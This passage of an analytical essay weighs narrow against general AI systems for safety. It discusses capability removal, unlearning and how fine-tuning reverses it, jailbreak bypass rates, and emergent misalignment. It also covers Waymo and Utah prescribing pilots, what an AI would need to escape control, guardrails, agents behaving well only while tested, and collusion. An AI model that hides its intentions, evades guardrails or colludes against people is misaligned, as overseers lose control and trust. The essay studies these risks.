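Without the removal, the new model would have gained about 57 points on its predecessor. The removal took away 9.5 of them, about a sixth. It doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that succeeds four times out of five is still very useful to an attacker.

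One explanation is that hacking skill mostly follows from general programming ability. A programmer who fixes a memory error has to understand what the program does when the error occurs, and an attacker needs the same understanding to exploit it. If so, filtering out most of the skill would also make the model worse at programming. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives coding as an example of this trade-off, since the same abilities are useful for both business and cyberattacks.

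But the two skills do not always improve together. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3 scored about 56% and K3.1 Pro about 61% on the company's own test of long coding tasks. That gain is small next to the jump from 33% to 81% in exploiting flaws, although the two scales aren't comparable.

K3 had also been surprisingly weak at hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, scored it at 32% on a different test, ExploitBench. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) puts the average for top US models at 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the weakness to a US official's allegation that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Anthropic's model Fable. If Fable refused to help with hacking, its outputs would have contained few examples for K3 to learn from. This explanation is speculative, but if it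 is right, the examples a model is trained on matter more than the 9.5-point difference suggests.

The timing of the removal may also explain why it did so little. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data before training began, whereas K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training. According to Maier, Moonshot removed security-related material from two later stages. The model could have kept what it learned about hacking from K3's original data, and the extra training in general programming could have made it better at using that knowledge. Someone would have to train two large coding models from scratch, one with security material and one without, to tell these explanations apart.

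Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the frontier of what AI can do in cyberattacks. The company was not trying to make a model that couldn't hack. Its limit is relative to other models and rises whenever they improve, whereas a niche-fitted system's limit would be set by its job.

### Unlearning

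Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it to a finished model instead of paying to train a new one. Most methods use two collections of text, one about the subject the model should forget and another about everything it should keep. Further training makes the model perform badly on the first while leaving its behaviour on the second unchanged.

Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, changes the network's internal activity. When the model reads text about the unwanted subject, the training pushes this activity in a direction unrelated to the original one, which scrambles the processing. The training also keeps the activity close to what it was for other text.

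In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking was about as good as data filtering at suppressing the biology knowledge when nobody tampered with the model. It was better in one respect, because the models failed to answer even when given a passage containing the answer. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the models further, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles that weren't about biology. The filtered models did not recover the knowledge this way.

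Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the effects of unlearning techniques. This is likely because unlearning leaves most of the underlying knowledge in the network and only blocks its use. Relearning is then fast because fine-tuning has to remove the block rather than teach the subject again.

Unlearning is therefore a poor safeguard for a model that anyone can download and retrain. It is more useful when a company keeps the weights private and does not let customers fine-tune them, because an attacker can then only try different prompts. Unlearning can also add to the protection that filtering provides. Models with both safeguards resisted several kinds of attack better than models with only one, although none withstood an attacker who retrained the model and also supplied the relevant text.

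### Restricting a model to permitted topics

Many companies that want a narrow product restrict what a general model will talk about, without trying to change what it knows. A bank might limit a general assistant to banking by putting an instruction at the start of every conversation, training the model to decline other requests, or running a separate classifier that blocks questions and answers on other topics.

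These measures are cheap and easy to adjust, and they work well enough for a customer who asks the bank's assistant for a recipe. But the model keeps all of its abilities, and anyone who gets round the restriction can use them. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still bypass the safeguards of leading models about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, but an attacker can keep trying. Anyone who has the model's weights can delete the instruction and the classifier.

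Topics are also a poor match for capabilities. A customer might ask the bank's assistant for a realistic example of a fraudulent email to learn how to spot one. That request is about banking, but the answer would be a phishing email. A stricter rule would block the email, along with some useful advice about fraud.

Topic restriction is closer to a limit on permissions than to a limit on ability. It may be enough for a low-risk product, but it does not make the underlying system narrow. A test that contains only polite questions about banking would not distinguish a restricted system from a narrow one.

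### Fine-tuning can change more than the niche

Developers usually fine-tune a general model to improve it in one area, but doing so can also change its behaviour elsewhere, even though they might reasonably expect it to stay much the same. Bengio and colleagues describe models that learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the security flaw. They then asked the model selected questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to humans, while the original model gave no such answers. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.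 The model seems to have learned something about the assistant's apparent intentions as well as the code.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later investigated why the change spreads, using models trained to give bad medical advice. They produced a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise changes in its behaviour on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back towards giving bad advice about everything. The broad solution also fitted the training examples better for a given size of change to the network. This makes some sense, because "give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else".

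The effects of training might also carry over to new situations less than developers want. Bengio and colleagues warn that safeguards developed in training may not hold in the more varied settings where people use a model.

Both outcomes are possible because a set of training examples usually fits several rules, some broad and some narrow, and the examples alone do not determine which one the model learns. With the insecure code, the broad rule was apparently easier to learn. When a company trains a model to be honest in a particular kind of conversation, a narrow rule about how to behave in those conversations may be easier to learn. Researchers don't fully understand what makes one rule easier to learn than another, so developers can't yet predict the result from the training data.

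A hospital that fine-tunes a general model on its own records therefore has to check which of the model's old abilities outside medicine remain, and whether its behaviour has changed on subjects the hospital never trained it on.

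## Holding a deployed system to its intended conditions

Instead of filtering or unlearning, the hospital could leave the model's abilities alone and limit where it may work, which inputs it may accept and what it may do. If the hospital wanted a model to look for pneumonia on chest X-rays, it could proceed as follows:

1. State the conditions. The model may read chest X-rays of adults from the hospital's two newer machines, and may only flag images for a radiologist.
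2. Detect when the conditions don't hold. Software rejects files that list a child's age or a different machine, and looks for images unlike the ones the developers tested.
3. Fall back to something safe. A radiologist reads every rejected image without the model's help.
4. Review the evidence before widening the conditions. The hospital tests the model on several hundred children's X-rays before letting it read them in practice.

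Detecting that a system is outside its intended conditions is usually the hardest part. Software can look up a patient's age, but no form lists everything unusual that might appear on an X-ray, such as an implant the developers had never seen. The fallback can also be a problem. An X-ray can usually wait for a radiologist, but a car that stops in the middle of a freeway creates a new danger.

### Waymo and the freeways

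Engineers design an automated vehicle for a set of conditions called its operational design domain, which can include the area, types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. SAE International, an engineering society, uses the domain to separate its two highest levels of automation. A level 4 car drives itself, and brings itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong, but only within its domain, while a level 5 car could drive anywhere a competent person can.

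Waymo's driverless taxis are level 4. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo raises the human figure to account for crashes that people don't report to the police. It makes no such adjustment for crashes that set off an airbag, and the reduction there is also 82%. An independent study of about 50 million miles, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

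This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on the roads Waymo's comparison covers. But the comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too few miles to draw conclusions, and it covers only cities that get hardly any snow.

Waymo had already begun carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company paused freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars were driving into construction zones, and in June it told federal regulators about more than a dozen such cases. It resumed the rides later in the year. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another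 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted they had continued after Waymo took corrective action in May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas, although the order applied only to California. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that the incidents were largely isolated.

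Road crews can close almost any stretch of freeway overnight, so construction closures were among the cars' operating conditions from the day Waymo opened freeways to passengers. Formally excluding closures from those conditions would not have helped much, because a car would still have had to recognise a closure to stay out of it. Waymo's cars can ask a person for advice in unusual situations, but that helps only if the car recognises the situation as unusual.

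Waymo can have a good safety record and still have trouble with closures, because an average can hide poor performance in rare conditions. Suppose a car meets a closure once every 100,000 miles and mishandles one in ten. A million-mile test would include about ten closures, and the car would have a 35% chance of handling all ten correctly (0.9¹⁰). If most mistakes don't cause a collision, crash statistics will miss them even over a much longer distance. The Route 101 incident would not have changed the 82% figure, even if that figure had included freeways.

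Review worked better than detection here, though it came late. The state barred the cars only from freeways, where they had failed, and they kept running on city streets. Potter reports that before letting them back on freeways, the department wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

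### Prescribing acne treatments in Utah

In October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Patients give some medical history and upload photos of their face in different lighting. The system analyses the photos and chooses from a short list of topical treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the pilot covers only mild to moderate acne. A clinician takes over if a patient needs another type of drug or isn't improving at the weekly check-ins.

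Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews each prescription afterwards, and later only a weekly sample. (Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would end it nearer the 600th.)

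The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists the state's conditions in its agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Nolla may offer only the services in its proposal, and all parties must agree in writing to any change to that proposal. Its terms of service may not disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs. Nolla must also send the state monthly reports that include how many patients it has treated and how they fared.

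This is a much narrower setting than a freeway, and the fallback is easy, since acne can wait for a doctor. But there are too few patients to reliably reveal rare mistakes. If a system makes no harmful errors in n cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its harmful error rate is about 3/n, which is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. If the system harmed one patient in 5,000, perhaps by treating something more serious as acne, there would be a 90% chance that it harmed none of the first 500. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which would probably have revealed such an error if the cases resembled real patients and somebody knew the right answer for each.

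In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions for chronic conditions since January 2026. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% after that. Counting reviews by drug class seems better if a system handles several kinds of case, because a good record with one drug may be weak evidence of how it will do with another.

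Doctors have still objected to that pilot. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter in April strongly recommending its suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent the next day. Some board members later helped develop the Nolla pilot.

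Nolla already hopes to use its system more widely. Its medical adviser told KSL that the company is exploring birth control, would like to treat patients from the age of 13, and sees promise in treating flu and urinary tract infections. Each new use would need new evidence, since a good record with acne doesn't show that the system can recognise which patients should avoid a particular contraceptive.

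### Intended purpose in law

Regulators of medical devices have long organised their rules around what a product is for. The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a device's intended purpose as the use the manufacturer states in its label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. US law has a similar concept, intended use. A heart-rate sensor sold to joggers as a fitness gadget can become a medical device if its maker sells it for detecting an irregular heartbeat. The manufacturer then has to show that the device is safe and works for that purpose.

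The EU AI Act uses the same idea. It defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. A system counts as high-risk largely because of its purpose, such as sorting job applications, judging who can get a loan or carrying out certain police work. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks and test it with that purpose in mind, and must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

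A general model fits this scheme poorly because it has no particular purpose to test against. Its developer might list "answering questions and helping with writing", but that description covers a poem, a medical diagnosis and a legal threat. The Act therefore has separate rules that require developers of general-purpose models to document them for the companies that build on them. A company that turns a general system into a high-risk one by giving it a new purpose takes on the provider's duties.

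Under this arrangement, neither the developer nor the customer has all the knowledge needed for a good assessment, because the developer doesn't know what every customer will do with the model and the customer can't inspect how it was trained. Sometimes there is no company between the developer and the user. When a nurse pastes a patient's notes into a general chatbot and asks what to do, nobody has declared a medical purpose or tested the chatbot for that ward.

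### What developers learn by building a narrow tool

An intended purpose is most useful when someone has had to define it in detail. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, the July 2026 policing paper, argues that building a narrow tool forces developers to define its purpose this way. To build one that estimates a person's risk of reoffending, they must first decide what counts as reoffending and collect past cases with known outcomes to train it on. They can then measure how often the tool is wrong and whether it is wrong more often for one ethnic group than another. They can also vary the inputs to see which ones affect the score most. Because the tool produces only a score, it is fairly clear where its contribution ends and a person's responsibility begins.

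With a general model, a police force can skip this work by writing a prompt. The paper describes four things that it loses:

- **A measure of accuracy.** There is no single correct summary of a witness statement. Every sentence can be true and the summary can still mislead by leaving something out.
- **A measure of bias.** A model might call one group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed". An error rate would not reveal this, and finding it takes careful reading of many outputs.
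- **A usable explanation.** The model can write convincing reasons for its answer that don't reflect how it reached the answer.
- **Clear responsibility.** To check a summary properly, an officer has to read the original statements, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

The paper recommends that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for specific police tasks. It also recommends that forces choosing a general system record why no narrow tool would do.

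This argument is convincing for open-ended writing, but less so when a general model has only a few possible outputs. A police force could have a general model sort incident reports into five categories and compare its choices with those of experienced officers on 1,000 past reports. That would produce an error rate as meaningful as a narrow tool's. Much of the benefit therefore comes from defining the task and collecting the right answers, which a careful organisation can do with either kind of model. But developers can't train a narrow tool without doing this work, while they can skip it with a general model. The paper also acknowledges that narrow tools have caused serious problems in criminal justice, so doing the work does not guarantee a good result.

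The paper would still class the five-category system as general-purpose, because "the distinction must follow the model, not the wrapper". That seems too strict if accuracy is the only concern, but it makes more sense for other risks, because the model behind the five categories keeps its other abilities and its supplier may update it in a way that makes earlier test results obsolete.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

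Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, reaches a similar preference through system safety, the branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from interactions among equipment, people and organisations. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Dobbe argues that a model can't be safe or unsafe by itself. A very accurate face-recognition system can do great harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. An unreliable weather forecast can be acceptable in aviation, because crews update it with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

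Dobbe's case against general systems rests on what Leveson called the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can build, but no physical limit stops a programmer from adding another function. Software can therefore grow until nobody understands what it should do or must never do. When problems appear, companies under commercial pressure often add another layer of software instead of reconsidering the design. Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case. For many safety-critical uses, Dobbe concludes, simpler models or something other than AI would make more sense, because engineers can then analyse the whole system and design safeguards into it.

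The brief draws on decades of experience with software accidents, but it doesn't compare accident rates for simpler and more complex systems doing the same job. It also supports simplicity more directly than narrowness. Waymo's software does one job but is very complicated, and on city streets it has a better safety record than the human drivers it replaces. A simpler driving system would be easier to analyse, but it might crash more often.

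Still, looking at the whole system could help with Waymo's freeway problem, because part of the solution may be outside the car. If road crews reported each closure to Waymo before putting out the cones, the company could reroute its cars and would depend less on the cars to recognise the closure themselves.

### How systems end up outside their niche

People can start using a system outside its niche without anyone deciding to widen that niche. The policing paper gives the example of an AI summary of an incident report, which may begin as a low-stakes way to save typing. Then a supervisor reads the summary instead of the report when deciding whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. The tool and its inputs are the same as before, so software that checks inputs would not detect the change. Somebody would have to keep track of who reads the summaries and what they use them to decide.

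Even where the inputs do change, detecting it is difficult. A common method is to compare each new input with the training data and raise an alarm if it looks too different. Suppose a robotaxi company makes a million trips, and 100 of them involve something its cars can't handle. Its detector catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary trips:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
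| 100 trips with a condition the car can't handle | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 ordinary trips | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only one alarm in 112 is real, and the detector still misses ten dangerous trips. Making it more sensitive would catch some of those ten but add many more false alarms. If each alarm makes a car stop or call for help, the company will be tempted to make the detector less sensitive. A hospital could probably have a radiologist read an extra 1% of X-rays, so the same detector might work well there. The detector also can't catch an unfamiliar situation that produces ordinary-looking data.

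How well a restriction on a general model holds depends largely on where it is enforced. Suppose a clinic uses a general model to prescribe, and its pharmacy software accepts only ten drug codes. The software will reject any other drug, even if someone tricks the model into prescribing it. An instruction telling the model to prescribe only those ten drugs would be much weaker, like the instruction that keeps a bank's assistant to banking.

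Even the stronger limit covers only prescriptions. If the model also chats with patients, it could tell one of them to stop taking another medicine, and the pharmacy software would never see the message. The clinic could also restrict the model to messages that doctors have written in advance. Each limit blocks one way of using the model's extra abilities, and the clinic has to anticipate every way that matters.

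## What narrow systems make safer, alone and in combination

The clinic would have fewer uses to anticipate if its model had fewer abilities to begin with. How much safer that would make the model depends on the danger. Narrowness might make a system less able to escape human control, easier for engineers to check, or less useful to criminals. The evidence is different for each of these claims.

### The skills an escape would take

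Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, sketch what an AI agent would have to do to escape human control and stay free. It would have to plan over a long period, hide its intentions, and gain money and influence by persuading people or hacking computers. It would also need a means of overpowering people, such as an engineered virus. A system that predicts protein structures or finds tumours in scans is unlikely to have the general knowledge for this, even if it is far better than any human at its task.

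The argument works because an escape needs all of these skills. If it takes four, and a general agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each, the agent succeeds at all four 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If its chance at one of them falls to 1%, its overall chance falls to 0.7% (0.9³ × 0.01). So a developer may not have to remove every dangerous skill, as long as the system can't get the missing one from somewhere else. Bengio and colleagues note that it might work with another agent that has the skill, or find a way to create a more capable version of itself.

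They also suggest how to build such a system. A general AI with no goals of its own would write training examples in one field, and developers would train a narrow AI on them. If the field has little to do with persuasion or hacking, they think developers could be confident that the narrow AI cannot escape by itself.

On this argument, which fields a system covers matters more than how many. A system that read X-rays, forecast the weather and played chess would cover three unrelated fields and still lack the skills on the list. But one that only wrote software might be able to hack, which is among the most important of those skills, since Moonshot tried to remove hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro and most of the ability remained. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, calls recent cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI.

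Bengio and colleagues reach this conclusion by reasoning about capabilities and do not test it. Their reasoning seems convincing for a system like AlphaFold, whose developers know what went into its training. It is weaker for a pruned or fine-tuned general model, because the people who modified it may not know which skills are left.

### Restricted actions and a guardrail

A developer can combine narrow knowledge with other limits. Bengio and colleagues use a variant of Aguirre's three circles in which an agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances", the actions it can take, to be dangerous. A self-driving car has goals, but its knowledge covers only driving, and its designers can limit its actions to steering, braking and accelerating. Bengio and colleagues say such limits might make a narrow agent safe enough to operate, though some risk would remain.

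The next layer is a guardrail, a second AI that checks each action before the agent carries it out. Their candidate is a proposed system called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals. It would work in three steps:

1. Work out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, since rules written in ordinary language are ambiguous.
2. Estimate the probability that the proposed action would violate at least one of them.
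3. Block the action if the probability is above a set threshold.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. Suppose two explanations of how the software works fit the evidence equally well. If the first is right, the patch has a 10% chance of crashing a hospital's records system, and if the second is right, it has none. A model that picks the second explanation will report no risk. Scientist AI would average over both and report a 5% risk, which would block the patch if the threshold were 1%.

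This guardrail would not itself be narrow, because to foresee harm it would have to know about much more than the guarded system's task. Bengio and colleagues also say it must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Its safety would come from having no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from Bengio's non-profit LawZero and several universities, presents a formal argument that a system trained this way can predict what agents will do without becoming one. The argument does not cover what happens if somebody builds the predictor into an agent, which was Tallinn's worry about oracles in 2011.

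A guardrail's assessment can also mislead the agent that receives it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent that consulted SafePred, a different guardrail from the one Bengio and colleagues propose, while handling an appeal over a video. SafePred predicted zero risk. The agent took this to mean that it had met all the procedural conditions for the appeal, which a forecast of no harm doesn't show, and went ahead with its original plan. This is a single case with a general agent, but a narrow agent's operators could make the same mistake.

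### Whether narrow systems are easier to check

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that stable products built for one purpose are well suited to extensive testing before release. One reason is that a narrow system is less likely to deceive its testers. Bengio and colleagues note that tests of a general agent may catch deception but can't rule it out, because a capable agent could behave well until the tests are over. A tumour detector can't detect that it is being tested, so its results are easier to trust.

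The other reason is that there may be less to test. A program that recommends one of ten drugs on the basis of five yes/no questions has only 32 possible inputs (2⁵), and a pharmacist could check them all in an afternoon. But if the program also took a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels as input, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, far more than anybody could check. The tumour detector is as narrow as the drug program but can't be tested in this way, so some of the benefit that people credit to narrowness comes from simplicity instead.

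At the other extreme, where an agent can write and run any program, there is a mathematical limit on checking. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides which programs an agent may run on a general-purpose computer. The guardrail is "sound" if it blocks every dangerous program and "complete" if it blocks only dangerous ones. The paper proves that no algorithm can be both, if "dangerous" refers to what a program does and applies to some programs but not others. Such a guardrail would have to decide whether any given program has a certain behaviour, which no algorithm can do. A list of forbidden programs fails too, because infinitely many programs do the same dangerous thing.

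The theorem does not rule out a cautious guardrail that blocks every dangerous program and some safe ones. It also does not apply to pharmacy software that accepts only ten drug codes, since someone can check each code. Both points favour restricting what a system can run or output, which an engineer can do whether the underlying model is narrow or general.

A narrow system can pass an enormous number of tests and still have a serious weakness. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat it, and reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that the opponent won more than 97% of its games. Human amateurs could beat this opponent. It beat KataGo by letting KataGo build a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo did not recognise as a threat. Millions of games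 against itself in training had not removed this weakness.

Nobody gets hurt when a Go program loses, but Waymo's trouble with freeway closures was also a failure inside the system's own task.

### Misuse, and specialities that are dangerous in themselves

A narrow system is of little use for crimes outside its field, but it may be exactly what a criminal wants for crimes within it.

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that loss of control may depend on general intelligence but argues that several other serious risks do not. An expert who wants to make a new biological weapon needs a model that is very good at biology, even if it is bad at everything else. The article's main example of harm that may already have happened is GPT-4o, whose extreme flattery may have played a part in several suicides. GPT-4o is a poor example for this argument because it is a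 general model.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment with software that proposed new molecules and scored them. The software belonged to the researchers' company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, and normally rewarded molecules for acting on a chosen biological target and penalised them for being toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, which had not been in the training data, and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

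The researchers did not make any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many of the predictions were right. Making one would take ingredients, equipment and considerable skill. A tool like this mainly helps experts, whereas a general assistant might help a beginner with the steps between a prediction and a finished molecule.

Fitting the system more closely to its job would not have removed this danger, because a company that wants safe drugs has to predict which molecules are poisonous. Controlling who can use or change the software would help more. The same is true of Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues say somebody could misuse to design bioweapons or write propaganda, even though it has no goals.

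### Comprehensive AI Services

Many jobs need more than one skill, so an economy that relied on narrow systems would have to combine them. Drexler's model of Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is the most detailed account of how it might do so. He developed the model as an alternative to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that keeps improving itself until it far surpasses humanity.

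The basic unit is a service, which Rohin Shah's summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines as an AI system that delivers bounded results for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. A translation service, for example, receives a text, returns a translation and stops. Drexler is happy for it to know a lot about history, chemistry and engineering, because this would improve its translations. A service may therefore have very broad knowledge despite its narrow task, whereas his 2015 plan was to limit what each system knows.

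The model develops as follows:

1. Companies build AI services for more and more tasks.
2. Some of these tasks are part of AI research, such as searching for better network designs. Automating them makes it faster to build other services.
3. In time, services cover every stage of development. They interpret a customer's request, ask about anything unclear, propose a design, build it, test it, and monitor and upgrade the result.
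4. A customer with a task that no existing service performs can then order a new one.

After the last step, the services together can do any task, although no single service can do them all. Drexler says that "comprehensive" in his model is effectively equivalent to "general" in artificial general intelligence. AI also keeps improving without any system rewriting itself, because the research services improve the parts developers use to build other services.

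Suppose a hospital wants to automate scheduling for its operating theatres. One service turns the request into a specification, another builds a scheduler and a third looks for cases where it fails. A manager approves the result. The scheduler cannot develop AI, and the development services have no control over the theatres.

Drexler sees safety advantages in this arrangement because engineers can test each component separately, limit the information it receives and record the messages between components. They can also have competing services criticise each other's proposals. He argues that training hard for a bounded task tends to remove whatever doesn't help with it, including elaborate long-term plans. Shah compares this to a racing car and a bus, each of which is good at one kind of driving because its designers gave up the other.

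He doesn't claim that the result would be safe, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services that can build anything could build a dangerous general agent, and he thinks somebody probably will build one unless others actively prevent it. Criminals could use the services too, and companies could use them to make products that are addictive or that harm people while pleasing them. Connected services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone designing them to, a possibility he says needs further study.

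### Would the services turn into one agent?

Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, doubted that the combination of services would be both safe and competitive. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single unified agent.

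In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai illustrates the problem with powerful services by imagining a strategic planning service that is asked for a plan to cure cancer. The service is bounded because it returns a plan and stops, but the plan could still include deceiving anyone who might interfere, or even causing human extinction. Shah replies that the danger would now be in the plan, where people could find it more easily than inside an agent. Dai worries that somebody in a hurry would remove the part that makes plans readable to people and send the plans straight to a machine.

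Many tasks are hard to divide neatly among weak services. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, and kept revising it. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the comments. Engineers can let a network learn its own internal divisions, but people may not be able to understand them, and then much of the transparency is lost. Shah similarly objects that deep learning has repeatedly done better when one network learns a whole task than when people design the stages.

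Ngo describes three ways in which separate services might turn into something like a single agent:

- **Shared abilities.** If many services need the same skills, such as understanding language, it is cheaper to build those skills once, in one system that can also pick up new tasks quickly.
- **An overseer.** Something has to choose and combine services for each new task. It would need broad knowledge and might have to manage plans that last for years. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them.
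- **Removing people.** When a chief executive can no longer improve on the AI's advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The AI might then run the company with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value.

Drexler agreed that the last of these was dangerous, and according to Ngo he considered it more relevant than other threats. Ngo expected him to answer the second by saying the overseer could also consist of bounded services. That is possible in principle, since companies manage long projects by dividing responsibility among many people. They would then disagree about how much dividing the work reduces performance, which they could not have settled with the systems of 2019.

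Dai also questions Drexler's expectation that people would have time to use advanced services to prepare defences before anyone built a dangerous general agent. Dai asks why somebody wouldn't put such an agent together from the services as soon as they could. The services that protect people might also be among the hardest to build, and so arrive later than others. Judging how a new technology will disrupt society takes very broad understanding, but designing it may not.

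### Foundation models and Drexler's reassessment

Drexler published his report just before large language models changed how companies build AI. He described a world of modular services that people combine like ordinary software products. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 discussion, points out that people instead mostly adapted foundation models from a few companies.

The more tasks there are to automate, the stronger the economic case for building one general model first. Suppose that training a separate system from scratch costs $10 million per task, while a foundation model costs $1 billion to build and $100,000 to adapt to each task. For 100 tasks, either approach costs about $1 billion. For 1,000 tasks, separate systems cost $10 billion and the foundation model costs $1.1 billion.

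Participants in the discussion disagree about how much of Drexler's picture still holds. One argues that AI is heading towards a single unified system, because all copies of GPT-4 have the same memories and mostly the same values, and so have little reason to form rival groups. Another replies that GPT-4 is still a bounded service that answers a request and stops, and that its copies do not coordinate to pursue long-term goals. Both descriptions were reasonable in 2023. Since then, developers have given language models tools and longer tasks, so it is less accurate to say that they answer a request and stop.

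Drexler revisited his report in the same year. He thought the basic model still fitted, because people mostly used language models for particular services such as translation, summarising and writing code. But he had expected specialised systems to provide these services, and he acknowledged that one general system could provide them all. He now argued that general ability makes specialising easier, since adapting a broad model to a focused role takes little work.

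He also conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened the report's argument that fitting every ability into one agent would be needlessly complicated. He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and he found it worrying that a language model can act as a power-seeking agent if asked to. However, he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more useful or safer than a well-organised group of task-focused ones, and he expected the main threat to be people who misuse AI.

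This reply defends the services model better than it defends narrow systems. In the 2019 version, a translation service might know a lot but could only translate. In the 2023 version, the translation service may be a general model that has been told to translate but keeps its other abilities. The limits are now on its role, its permissions and the messages it can send, so the argument that it lacks the skills to escape no longer applies.

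More recent accounts suggest that Drexler has kept his main view. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that he describes AI as an ecology rather than a single system and stresses the institutions people will need to direct it. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his recent writing, includes the idea that coordinated small models could beat large ones at narrow tasks, which might bring superintelligence nearer but also make it safer. If he is right, services could become narrow again, though tests of small models on single requests can't settle the question.

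### Collusion

A group of narrow agents may have a combination of skills that no member has alone. If one agent can hack and another can persuade people, the pair can do both. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat collusion as a risk for narrow agents as well as general ones. They argue that agents could collude without being programmed to, if cooperating at people's expense helped each of them reach its goals more easily.

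They give no example, but economists have produced a mild one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and their only goal was profit. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually raised them again.

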